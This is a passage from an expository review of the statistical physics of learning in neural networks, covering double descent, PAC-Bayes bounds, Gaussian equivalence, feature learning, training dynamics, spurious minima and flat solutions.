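With σ² = 0.25, the error falls from 1 without any data to 0.75 at α = 0.5. It then rises to 2.35 at α = 0.9 and becomes infinite at α = 1, before falling to 0.25 at α = 2. At α = 1, only one weight vector fits the examples. Some combinations of the inputs hardly vary in the training data, and the student needs enormous weights to reproduce the noise along them. With fewer examples, many weight vectors fit, and the shortest one avoids such large weights.

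This model cannot explain why very large networks do best, because d is both the number of weights and the dimension of the data. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, separated the two. Their network has N hidden units with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights, with a penalty λ on their size. They derived the exact test error in the limit where N, n and d go to infinity at fixed ratios. When λ is very small, the test error peaks at N = n, even if the labels contain no noise, and then falls as N grows. If the noise is weak enough, networks with far more units than examples and almost zero training error have the lowest test error. Simulations agreed closely with the formula.

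Exact calculations also show when there is no peak. Mei and Montanari found that it vanishes when λ is optimal for each network, and *What causes the test error?* (2020) cites a proof of the same effect for linear regression with finite data. Loog and colleagues add that the perceptron with the largest safety margin has no peak.

VC and Rademacher bounds are consistent with all of these curves, since an upper bound can be true and uninformative. But they only get weaker as the function class grows, and nobody could have derived the second descent from them. The second descent can be derived from the exact theory, though the theory only partly predicted it in advance. Physicists already knew about the peak in 1990, but experiments drew attention to the success of very large networks, and the formula for random features came later. Mei and Montanari derived that formula using random matrix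 theory rather than replicas.

A popular explanation of the second descent is that training selects the simplest function that fits the data, for example the one with the shortest weight vector. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern simple classes of functions, and that no theorem of this kind connects the simplicity of a single function with generalization. An exact formula provides such a connection only for the data it assumes. In the regression example, the shortest solution at α = 0.9 does worse than an untrained student that always answers zero.

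### Bounds that depend on the data

PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees that are stronger for some functions than for others. One fixes a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. The student then draws its weights from another distribution, Q, which may depend on the data. The guarantee holds for every input distribution, and is stronger the closer Q is to P, as measured by the relative entropy KL(Q‖P). *From Approximation to Emergence* reports that researchers have used this method to obtain informative bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

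For the Gibbs student, the physicists' calculation gives this distance. P is uniform over the sphere of weight vectors, and Q is uniform over those that fit all the examples. KL(Q‖P) is then −log Z, where Z is the fraction of the sphere that fits all the examples. Since the Gibbs student makes no training errors, a standard PAC-Bayes theorem bounds its generalization error by 1 − exp(log Z/n) in the high-dimensional limit. The values in the table come from the replica formula for log Z.

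When α is above 2, the table gives a lower estimate of the Rademacher bound, an estimate that Abbara and colleagues also use in a proof. Hebb's rule fits a fraction Φ(1/√α) of random labels, so Rad is at least 2Φ(1/√α) − 1.

| Examples per dimension, α | Gibbs student, exact error | PAC-Bayes bound | Rademacher bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.22 | at least 0.25 |
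| 100 | 0.006 | 0.047 | at least 0.080 |

The Gibbs student's error falls below 1 per cent with 62 examples per dimension. To guarantee this, the PAC-Bayes bound needs about 670 examples per dimension and the Rademacher bound needs 6,400 or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classical theory, which has a stronger VC bound for students that make no training errors. That bound falls roughly as (log α)/α, like the PAC-Bayes bound, but with a larger constant.

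Computer scientists and physicists combined their methods in the 1990s. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) sorts the functions in a class by their generalization error and, at each level of error, weighs the number of functions against the chance that a given one fits all n examples. The rough count that gave a threshold of 1.448 for the binary perceptron is a calculation of this type. It proves that above this ratio, for large d, any student that fits the data has practically no error. A bound based only on the total number of candidates, 2ᵈ, still allows an error of 37 per cent at α = 1.5.

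These bounds can therefore reproduce sudden transitions, which VC bounds miss, and can be derived without replicas. But the theory of Haussler and colleagues requires knowing the input distribution and covers only finite classes of functions.

### Rare failures, adversaries and the choice of distribution

A student with a low average error can still fail in ways that are easy to provoke. For example, a perceptron student with an error of 1 per cent has weights at an angle of 0.01π to the teacher's. An adversary who knows both weight vectors can change an input at right angles to the teacher's weights without changing the correct label. If inputs have a million dimensions, a change of about 2 per cent of the input's length is enough to make the student wrong for half of all inputs. Theorists can calculate the error rate under such attacks in the same model, but they first have to specify what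 the adversary may do.

Classical bounds don't protect against failures here either, because they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The "worst case" is taken over possible distributions, not over single inputs. The advantage of these bounds is that they hold for a finite number of examples, with a stated probability of failure, and without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. A calculation in the high-dimensional limit provides none of these three properties by itself.

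Universality, meaning that many details of the distribution do not affect the error, is the strongest reply to the charge that typical-case results depend on an arbitrary distribution. Mei and Montanari found that their random features, which are far from Gaussian, give the same error as suitably chosen Gaussian inputs, although their original data were uniform on a sphere. The final report on CORDIS for Zdeborová's first ERC grant goes further, stating that the theory can describe learning curves on realistic data sets for simple networks. Maleki and colleagues still list moving beyond Gaussian inputs as an open problem for high-dimensional statistics as a whole.

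## Structured data and feature learning

In the classical teacher-student model, the student has only one or a few units, which makes it far simpler than a modern network. The d entries of each input are independent random numbers, so an input shown as an image would look like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) wrote that their own field's models do not capture even the covariance of real data, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together.

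### The hidden manifold model

Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, but estimates based on distances between similar images suggest that about 14 numbers are enough to specify where it lies among the others. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the estimate is about 35. The images in each dataset therefore seem to lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface inside the larger space, which mathematicians call a manifold.

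Goldt and colleagues built a model with this property. It draws p independent Gaussian numbers c, the latent coordinates, which in a picture of a face might stand for things like pose and lighting. A fixed matrix F mixes them, and a non-linear function f acts on each of the d results:

x = f(Fc/√p).

The teacher computes the label from c, but the student sees only x.

The entries of x are correlated and do not follow a bell curve, so the replica calculation for independent inputs no longer applies. However, a hidden unit of the student uses x only through a weighted sum w·x. This is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, and Goldt and colleagues showed that, when d and p are large, such sums are Gaussian, as in the central limit theorem. For the student, each entry xᵢ is then equivalent to

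a + b uᵢ + s zᵢ,

where uᵢ is the i-th entry of Fc/√p, zᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise, a is the average of f(u), b is the average of u f(u), and s² is the variance of f(u) minus b². If f is the sign function, so that every pixel is black or white, then b² = 2/π. About 64 per cent of a pixel's variance is a linear signal and the other 36 per cent acts as noise, although the model contains no noise.

This is an example of Gaussian equivalence, in which replacing the inputs with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance does not change the training and test errors. It holds only if the student's weights do not align too closely with the columns of F or with products of those columns. Otherwise a few latent coordinates can dominate the sum, and the central limit theorem fails.

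With d = 10,000, p = 100 and two hidden units in each network, the predicted error matched the error from a single training run. The error rises with the number of latent coordinates. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) extended the approach to inputs produced by networks trained to generate images. It gives rigorous conditions for single-layer generators and relies on experiments for deeper ones.

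### Learning curves for real images

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, applied the idea to real images without using a generator. They turned each image into a list of features, such as its raw pixels, random combinations of them or the outputs of an already trained network. Over the whole data set, they measured the covariance of the features and the average product of each feature with the label. They then used these measurements in equations they had proved for Gaussian features to calculate the error of a student trained on n of the images.

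For ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, the theory's predicted squared errors matched experiments on telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, and on telling clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The theory also correctly predicted where the double-descent peak occurs.

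The squared error of ridge regression depends only on covariances, and random matrix theory shows that their effect is the same for a broad class of distributions. The theory's success with ridge regression therefore does not show that images are nearly Gaussian. When Loureiro and colleagues used the same features but counted misclassified images, theory and experiment clearly disagreed. The theory also failed for logistic regression trained to tell animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR10 photographs. It succeeded for logistic regression on images produced by a generative network and labelled by a teacher network, so a test on realistic-looking images can be misleading.

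Even for ridge regression, the prediction became worse as n approached the size of the full data set. In the model, the student eventually matches the teacher and makes no errors, while on real images some error remains. The method also needs covariances measured on all 70,000 images, so it explains a learning curve but can't be used to predict how many images an engineer should collect. The final report on Zdeborová's first ERC grant states that the theory describes learning curves on realistic data. This is therefore true of ridge regression but much less so of classification.

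### Fixed features and learned features

In these experiments, the student adjusted only its last layer, while the features stayed fixed. Kernel methods work the same way, usually with infinitely many fixed features. Networks can behave similarly if they are so wide that their hidden weights hardly move during training, which theorists call lazy training. In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden weights adapt to the task.

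Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, gave an example in which this makes a large difference. The student has to distinguish two classes of inputs, both Gaussian with mean zero. In one class, all directions have variance 1. In the other, one unknown direction u has a larger variance (6 in the experiments).

A linear function of the input is useless here because both classes have the same mean. The student needs the square of u·x. A network can learn this by aligning a few hidden units with u, and in the experiments a number of examples proportional to d was enough. With that many examples, random features did no better than guessing, as a replica calculation had predicted. They solved the task only with a number of examples proportional to d². A fixed-feature method has to build the square from the products xᵢxⱼ, and there are about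 d²/2 of them. For d = 1,000, that is about 500,000 products, while u has only 1,000 components.

### What one gradient step can learn

Training can produce such an alignment surprisingly fast, as single-index models show. In these models, the label is some function g(z) of one projection z = w*·x of a Gaussian input, where w* has length 1. (In a multi-index model the label depends on several projections, as it does for the committee of perceptrons.) Suppose a hidden unit starts with random weights w of length 1, and the network's output is initially close to zero. The first step of gradient descent then moves w in the direction of

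(1/n) Σ yₖ σ′(w·xₖ) xₖ,

where σ′ is the slope of the unit's activation function, the fixed function that it applies to its weighted sum. This is Hebb's rule with an extra factor. If y is correlated with z, the sum generally has a component of fixed size along w*, while its random part has a length of about √(d/n). With n proportional to d, a single large step therefore gives the unit a substantial overlap with the teacher.

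If y = z² − 1, however, y is uncorrelated with z, so the step can find w* only through the chance overlap between w and w*, which is about 1/√d. The useful component is then also only about 1/√d, and it exceeds the random part only when n is at least of order d². In general, one step needs about dˡ examples, where l, called the information exponent, is the lowest degree of a polynomial in z that is correlated with y and uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree.

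In 2023 Yatin Dandi, Krzakala, Loureiro and two colleagues showed that when n is proportional to d, the hidden units can learn only a single direction in one step, but they can learn others in later steps. Suppose y = z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two different projections. The first step finds z₁. The hidden units then respond to z₁, so the product z₁z₂ gives them a direct correlation with z₂, which the second step can use.

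Dandi, Krzakala, Zdeborová and others showed in 2024 that using the same examples twice also helps. After one step, the unit's weighted sum for a training example depends partly on that example's own label, so the second step depends on non-linear functions of the label. For instance, the label y = z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is correlated with it. Two steps with about d examples can therefore find a direction that one step would need about d³ examples to find.

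A step of this kind also invalidates Gaussian equivalence for the hidden layer. Before the step, the nonlinear part of each unit's output is nearly unrelated to the label and can be replaced with noise. Afterwards, the unit responds strongly to z, so the nonlinear part carries information about the label. The equivalent Gaussian model discards this information and overestimates the error. Gaussian equivalence for the inputs is more robust. When Goldt and colleagues also trained the first layer in the hidden manifold model, its units specialised while their weighted sums of the inputs remained Gaussian.

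### Correlations beyond pairs of pixels

A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance. Real images also contain correlations among three or more pixels that do not follow from those between pairs, for example at sharp edges. Higher-order cumulants measure these correlations and are zero for Gaussian data. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment by Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Goldt, who removed these correlations from each class of the CIFAR10 training images. The test accuracy of various deep networks dropped by up to 65 percentage points.

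Székely and colleagues changed their two-class task to find out how much data it takes to learn from such correlations. Both classes now have the same mean and covariance. In one class, the input's component along the hidden direction u is a mixture of Gaussian noise and a random choice between +1 and −1, so the lowest-order cumulant that differs between the classes is the fourth.

They proved that no method can reliably distinguish the classes if n grows more slowly than d. In small systems, an exhaustive search over all candidate directions began to succeed when n was about d. Low-degree polynomials need about d² examples, which suggests a hard phase between about d and d² examples, though the evidence is conjectural, as it is for other hard phases. Two-layer networks learned the task with about d² examples, roughly matching the best known efficient algorithms. Random features did no better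 than chance with that many examples, because they can learn only quadratic functions from d² examples and this task needs a polynomial of degree four. By the same counting, random features would need about d⁴ examples.

A hidden direction is a very simple structure. Székely and colleagues also tested artificial images with sharp edges, in which many directions carry information. Even when these images had only 20 pixels, a network close to lazy training had not learned to distinguish them from Gaussian inputs after 20,000 examples.

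### Data with a hierarchy

None of these tasks explains why networks should be deep, since one hidden layer is enough to find a few directions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023), from Wyart's group, therefore introduced the random hierarchy model, in which data have parts made of smaller parts.

The model generates an input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. Each class can produce any of m strings of s high-level symbols. Each of these symbols can produce any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The final string has d = sᴸ symbols. The rules are chosen at random, but no string can come from two symbols. The m strings that one symbol can produce are synonyms, so exchanging one for another never changes the label.

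Take eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms for each symbol, and three levels of pairs. This gives strings of eight symbols, and all 8⁸ ≈ 16.8 million strings are possible. In experiments, deep networks needed about

n ≈ (number of classes) × mᴸ

examples to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. The formula gives about 4,100 in this case. Two-layer networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings. Adding a fourth level would square the number of possible strings but multiply the requirement for a deep network only by eight.

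The explanation is again a correlation. Since the rules are random, some pairs of neighbouring symbols occur more often in certain classes than in others, and synonymous pairs have the same correlations with the classes. Chance fluctuations hide these correlations until the network has seen as many examples as the formula requires. It can then recognise which pairs are interchangeable and treat each group as a single symbol, which removes one level from the problem. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the hidden layers changed. The layers became insensitive to the swaps at the same number of examples at which the error fell.

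Deep networks under lazy training also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy, so depth alone was not sufficient. These results are strong evidence that learned features and depth work together, but the model has a fixed tree and no ambiguous strings, which makes it much simpler than real language or images.

### Networks as wide as their input

When the number of hidden units m grows in proportion to the input dimension d, a few overlaps can no longer describe the network. It has about d² weights, and its overlaps form a matrix that grows with the network. If the number of training examples n is only proportional to d, the extra units bring no benefit. According to *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), kernel methods are then already optimal for a random teacher of this kind. Networks start to do better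 when n is proportional to d², but the Gaussian equivalence used in the calculation no longer holds there.

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved this case for hidden units that square their weighted sums. Apart from noise, the teacher's output is then

y = (1/m) Σ (wⱼ·x)²/d,

with j running over the hidden units. The output depends on the weights only through the matrix S = (1/m) Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ, so the student has to recover one symmetric matrix from n measurements. If κ = m/d is at most 1 and the labels contain no noise, perfect learning becomes possible at

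n/d² = κ − κ²/2,

and for wider teachers at n/d² = ½. This is simply the number of independent entries in such a matrix, divided by d². With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, it takes about 375,000 examples.

There is no hard phase here, because a variant of AMP attains the Bayes-optimal error at every n/d². In simulations without noise, a single run of ordinary gradient descent had about twice the optimal squared error, and averaging the outputs of many runs brought the error close to the optimum. This is what one would expect if each run ended at a random set of weights that fits the data. The teacher is then like one more random draw, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

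Squaring is a special case because many different sets of hidden weights give the same S, so the student can never identify the teacher's individual units. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to more general activation functions and to several hidden layers, again with widths proportional to d and n proportional to d². This regime is near interpolation, meaning that the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. The teacher has random weights, and the student is matched to it, with the same architecture.

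One can split the teacher's function into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The linear part has d coefficients, the quadratic part about d²/2 and the cubic part about d³/6. With about d² examples, the student can learn the linear and quadratic parts directly, but the higher-order parts have too many coefficients for this. At low n/d², the higher-order parts therefore act as noise, and the student learns only a quadratic approximation of the teacher. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights.

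Above a critical n/d², the student's hidden units specialise, as they do in the committee machine, and the student can then learn all the higher parts at once. If the teacher's output weights are all equal, the units specialise together and the error drops abruptly. Otherwise, units with large output weights specialise first. With a tanh activation, which has no quadratic part, the error stays flat until the first transition. In a network with two hidden layers, the layer next to the input specialises before the other layer or at the same time.

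The predicted errors agreed closely with simulations of networks with 150 to 200 inputs. But Barbier and colleagues tested the prediction for specialised students by starting the simulations near the teacher's weights, which are not available in real training. From random starting weights, both a sampling algorithm and Adam, a standard training method, got stuck at the level of the universal phase. When the output weights were equal or took only a few values, the time to escape grew exponentially with d. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive. Making the student five times as wide as the teacher reduced Adam's error by about as much as averaging five solutions would, but did not lead to specialisation.

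More data may help the student specialise sooner. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) estimates that the number of samples needed for specialisation during training grows as a fixed power of the width. The power depends on what is left to learn after the linear and quadratic parts. Very unequal output weights also seem to help. Nguyen (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied teachers whose features decline in strength as a power law with exponent β. As the student learns these features one after another, the optimal error falls as n^(1/(2β) − 1), or as 1/√n for β = 1. In experiments, Adam came close to this when the student's width roughly matched the number of features it could learn from the data.

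Barbier and colleagues derived their formulas with the replica method, and some may not be exact. For squared activations and Gaussian weights, a rigorous result rules out specialisation, but their numerical solution shows it when the network is narrower than its input. They suspect a numerical error because the two answers for the free entropy differ by at most about 1 per cent.

The choice of teacher is a greater limitation, because a network with random weights is not typical of the functions people want to learn. Barbier and colleagues defend the choice by noting correctly that networks can represent a very wide range of functions. They also tested the theory on MNIST images reduced to 12 by 12 pixels, and it agreed well with simulations except when there were few examples. But a random teacher supplied the labels, so the student was not learning to recognise digits.

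## How training finds its way among solutions

The Bayes-optimal error depends only on the data and the process that generated them. Gradient descent starts from random weights and moves downhill on the training error, but it may not reach the best weights. It can stall early, as Adam did when it learned from random teachers as wide as their inputs. If many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, gradient descent returns only one of them, and they may differ in their error on new data. To predict the error of a trained network, theorists therefore have to follow the training itself.

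### Learning from each example once

Training is easiest to analyse when the network sees each example once, takes one small gradient step and never uses that example again. This is called online learning. In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved it for a student with K hidden units and a teacher with M. Hidden unit i of the student computes a weighted sum hᵢ = wᵢ·x, and the student's output ŷ is the sum of g(hᵢ) over all units, where g is an S-shaped function. The teacher's output y has the same form, with weight vectors w*ₘ of length 1 and weighted sums h*ₘ. Each example changes the student's weights by

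Δwᵢ = (η/d) δᵢ x, with δᵢ = g′(hᵢ)(y − ŷ),

where η is the learning rate.

The order parameters are the overlaps between student and teacher units, Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·w*ₘ, and those among student units, Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ. Multiplying the update by w*ₘ shows that one example changes Rᵢₘ by (η/d) δᵢh*ₘ. Over many examples these small changes add up, and their random parts average out. Let α be the number of examples seen so far divided by d, so that it acts as time. In the high-dimensional limit,

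dRᵢₘ/dα = η⟨δᵢh*ₘ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢhₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖhᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩,

where ⟨…⟩ is the average over a new input.

The student has not been trained on the new input, so the weighted sums are Gaussian and their covariances are the overlaps. The right-hand sides therefore depend only on the overlaps, so the equations are closed. If the student and teacher each have three hidden units, 15 equations describe the training of the student's 3d weights.

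### The plateau

In this example, the student's error drops quickly, stays almost constant for a long time, and then falls to zero. On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap, 1/√15 (about 0.26), with every teacher unit, so each one points towards the average of the teacher's three vectors. For small η, the plateau error is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student that always answers zero. To improve further, the units have to specialise, but while they are alike, the gradient pushes each of them equally towards all three teacher units.

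This symmetric state is unstable. If one student unit has a slightly larger overlap with one teacher unit, the difference grows exponentially, by a factor of e for every 21.7/η examples per dimension according to Saad and Solla's formula. Random starting weights give differences of about 1/√d, so with η = 0.1 and d = 10,000 the plateau lasts for roughly 700 examples per dimension. After the plateau, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. A smaller learning rate makes the plateau longer, but a learning rate above about 5.4/K prevents the student from reaching zero error.

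The plateau also occurs outside online learning. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* reports the same plateaus in simulations with a fixed training set, and attributes them to the fact that exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged.

### Students larger than their teacher

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that, for training of any fixed length α, the actual overlaps differ from those the equations predict by at most a constant times 1/√d on average. They then used the equations to study students that have more hidden units than the teacher and learn from labels with noise of variance σ².

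When the output weights are fixed at 1 and training adjusts only the first layer, extra units do harm. For S-shaped units and a small learning rate, the final error is approximately

(ησ²/2π)(K − M + M/√3).

If the teacher has two units, a student with five has 3.6 times the error of a student with two. The extra units have no teacher unit to match and only fit noise. Without noise, the error goes to zero for any student with at least as many units as the teacher.

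When training adjusts both layers, the effect of adding student units depends on the activation function. With S-shaped units, the error falls as the number of student units K grows, and it falls as 1/K if the teacher has one unit. Several student units copy the same teacher unit and their output weights add up to the teacher's, so the student averages several noisy estimates. With linear units or rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, h) for input h, the error does not depend on K. Better weights exist for these networks, and gradient descent would stay at them if it started there, but it does not find them from small random weights.

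Extra units can raise the error, lower it or leave it unchanged, although the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, is the same in all of these cases. The common explanation that large networks succeed because this algorithm by itself favours solutions that generalize is therefore at least incomplete. The harm from extra units also depends on an unlimited supply of new examples. With small training sets, Goldt and colleagues found the lowest error in students larger than the teacher, even when they trained only the first layer.

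### Using the same data repeatedly

Developers usually train a network on the same examples many times. Coolen and Saad (2000) explained in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* that the weights then depend on those examples and the weighted sums are no longer Gaussian. Online theory cannot describe overfitting either, because every example is new to the student.

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, followed a single unit as it learned to separate two clouds of points centred on opposite vectors. Dynamical mean-field theory resembles the cavity method, but works with whole histories instead of equilibrium states. It describes one typical training example. If h(t) is the part of its weighted sum that comes from the example's random deviation from the centre of its cloud,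 then

dh/dt = −(λ + λ̂(t)) h(t) − s(t)F(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M(t,t′) h(t′) dt′ + ξ(t).

Here λ is the penalty on large weights, and λ̂(t) is the average curvature of the loss over the other examples. F(t) is proportional to the slope of this example's own loss, and s(t) is 1 when the example is in the current batch and 0 otherwise. The integral is a memory term. Earlier weights affected the updates from all the other examples, and those updates still influence the current weights. ξ(t) is Gaussian noise from the other examples.

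All examples obey the same equation, so λ̂, M and the covariance of ξ are averages over its solutions. One guesses their values, simulates many histories h(t), computes the averages, and repeats until they stop changing. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) proves equations of this kind for a family of training methods on Gaussian data.

The predictions agreed well with simulations at only d = 500. With two examples per dimension and no penalty on the weights, the unit learned to classify every training example correctly, but its error on new inputs reached a minimum early and then rose. Smaller batches delayed the minimum and reduced the later error, much as a weight penalty does. When the weights started at exactly zero, the first step already gave the Bayes-optimal error, and all further training increased it. That first step is Hebb's rule,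 which is optimal for two symmetric clouds.

### Bad minima that descent avoids

A spurious minimum is a set of weights that generalizes badly, but where no small change reduces the training error. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) found that gradient descent can succeed even when such minima are present, so their disappearance when there are enough data does not fully explain its success.

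In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019) studied a problem that does not involve a network, recovering a hidden vector from noisy products of its entries, taken in pairs and in triples. They derived a formula for the noise level at which descent starts to fail. If the noise on the triples has variance 1, descent succeeds as long as the noise on the pairs has a variance below 0.5. Descent therefore succeeds at 0.43 even though there are exponentially many spurious minima, which are gone at 0.37.

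Descent can reach the solution despite spurious minima because of the landscape's curvature. From a random start, it first approaches the highest and most numerous minima, called threshold states, which are barely stable because their smallest curvatures are close to zero. As the noise decreases, the curvature along one direction separates from the rest and becomes negative, turning the minimum into a saddle. This direction points partly towards the hidden vector, so descent can continue to the solution. Deeper spurious minima remain, but in high dimensions a random start almost never leads to them.

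The threshold from this argument matches numerical solutions of the equations for descent, but the argument is not a proof. AMP does better than descent here, because it tolerates noise of variance up to 1 on the pairs.

The same mechanism occurs in phase retrieval, where the teacher is a perceptron that outputs the weighted sum without its sign. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) predicted that gradient descent needs about 13.8 examples per dimension, compared with 1.13 for AMP. In simulations with 16,384 inputs, gradient descent failed at 6 examples per dimension, succeeded in some runs at 12, and succeeded quickly at 18. The prediction is approximate because it relies on a replica calculation of the threshold states.

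*The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) finds that, for a modified loss, the landscape around the random starting point has a downhill direction towards the teacher when there are more than 1.13 examples per dimension. Around the threshold states, where descent later stalls, this direction appears only above about 6.55 examples per dimension. Between these two values, descent can therefore start with useful information about the teacher and lose it later.

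### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Zecchina's group studied the solutions themselves. Their main example was the binary perceptron, which can store up to 0.833 patterns per weight. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved an old prediction that its typical solutions are isolated. At any sample ratio, almost every solution differs from every other in at least a fixed fraction of its weights. A typical solution only just stores about √d of the patterns, and flipping a single weight has a fair chance of spoiling each of these, so the probability that they all survive is about e^(−c√d), for some constant c.

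A program that changes a few weights at a time should have great difficulty finding such a solution. Yet by 2015 researchers knew of several simple algorithms that could store 0.69 to 0.75 patterns per weight, in a time almost proportional to d. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, showed that these algorithms find unusual solutions. For a solution w, let 𝒩(w, D) be the number of other solutions that differ from it in a fraction D of the weights. The local entropy is

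S(w, D) = (1/d) log 𝒩(w, D).

Around a typical solution, 𝒩 is zero for small D. To find exceptions, Baldassi and colleagues repeated the replica calculation with each solution weighted by a high power of 𝒩(w, D). They found dense clusters at every sample ratio below capacity. Near the centre of a cluster, the local entropy is almost as high as if every choice of weights were a solution. Solutions in these clusters are exponentially rare, but the algorithms find them. In simulations, one could start from an algorithm's solution and flip one weight at a time, keeping every pattern stored, until a sizeable fraction of the weights had changed.

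The replica-symmetric calculation starts to fail above about 0.77 patterns per weight. Baldassi and colleagues suspected that the clusters then become disconnected from the rest of a large region of solutions, which could explain why the algorithms stop working near that value.

Solutions in dense clusters also generalize better than typical ones when a teacher supplies the labels, even though the teacher is itself an isolated solution. A solution surrounded by many others is representative of them, so its answers resemble the Bayes-optimal student's majority vote.

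In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016), Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues used the idea to design algorithms. They ran several copies of a search at once and added a force that pulled the copies together, which favours places where many solutions are close to each other. With three copies and 0.3 patterns per weight, the number of steps simulated annealing needed grew roughly as d^1.7. Without the force, it grew exponentially.

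Mathematicians have confirmed part of this account. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that at low sample ratios a connected cluster of solutions spans almost the whole space of weights, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that no algorithm whose output changes little when the data change slightly can reliably find isolated solutions. It is still unknown whether the algorithms fail exactly where the wide cluster disappears. Smaller clusters, whose width is still proportional to d, probably exist up to capacity, so a large cluster alone does not make the problem easy.

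### Entropy-SGD and connected solutions

In networks with continuous weights, the counterpart of a dense cluster is a wide, flat valley in the training loss f. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, whose co-authors include Baldassi and Zecchina, replaced the count of solutions with an integral:

F(w, γ) = log ∫ exp(−f(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′.

The parameter γ sets the size of the neighbourhood. At the bottom of a valley with loss f₀ and curvatures aᵢ, F is approximately −f₀ − ½ Σ log(aᵢ + γ), plus a constant. With γ = 1, lowering one curvature from 99 to 0 raises F as much as reducing the loss by 2.3. Maximising F can therefore lead to a wide valley even when a narrow one is deeper.

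The gradient of F is γ(⟨w′⟩ − w), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of nearby weights, with low-loss weights counting more. Entropy-SGD estimates this average in an inner loop of 5 to 20 noisy gradient steps, with a spring-like force that keeps the search near w. It then moves w towards the average and repeats the process. In experiments on images and text, the error on new data was comparable to standard methods, and recurrent networks trained about twice as fast. These results show that the method is practical, but comparable errors are weak evidence that solutions in wide valleys generalize better.

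Later work examined whether different solutions are connected. In the negative perceptron, the weights are continuous and patterns may be misclassified by up to a fixed margin. Each pattern therefore rules out less than half of the sphere of possible weights, and the remaining region is no longer convex. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (2023) finds that the direct path between two typical solutions can pass through weights that are not solutions. But from solutions that satisfy every pattern with a large enough margin, the direct path to any other solution stays within the solution space, as if they were at the centre of a star. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) finds the same shape in a neural network with many more weights than it needs, and cites numerical evidence for it in deep networks.

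### The objection to flatness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on how one writes down the weights. In a ReLU unit with output v·max(0, w·x), multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the generalization error stays the same. But the curvature of the squared loss in the direction of v increases a hundredfold. The same function can therefore correspond to a flat minimum or an arbitrarily sharp one. The objection applies to Entropy-SGD, which measures ordinary distances between weights, but not to the binary perceptron, whose weights cannot be rescaled.

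Defenders of flatness reply that measures of it should correct for such rescaling, and *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one that does. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) notes that corrected measures correlate well with generalization. It offers the explanation that in a flat minimum, the boundaries between classes lie far from the training examples, so small changes in the weights do not cause errors. Corrected measures answer the objection to naive ones, but a correlation does not show that flatness causes good generalization. Flatness is also not necessary for it, since *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes artificial tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly.

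## Associative memory, modern Hopfield networks and memorization

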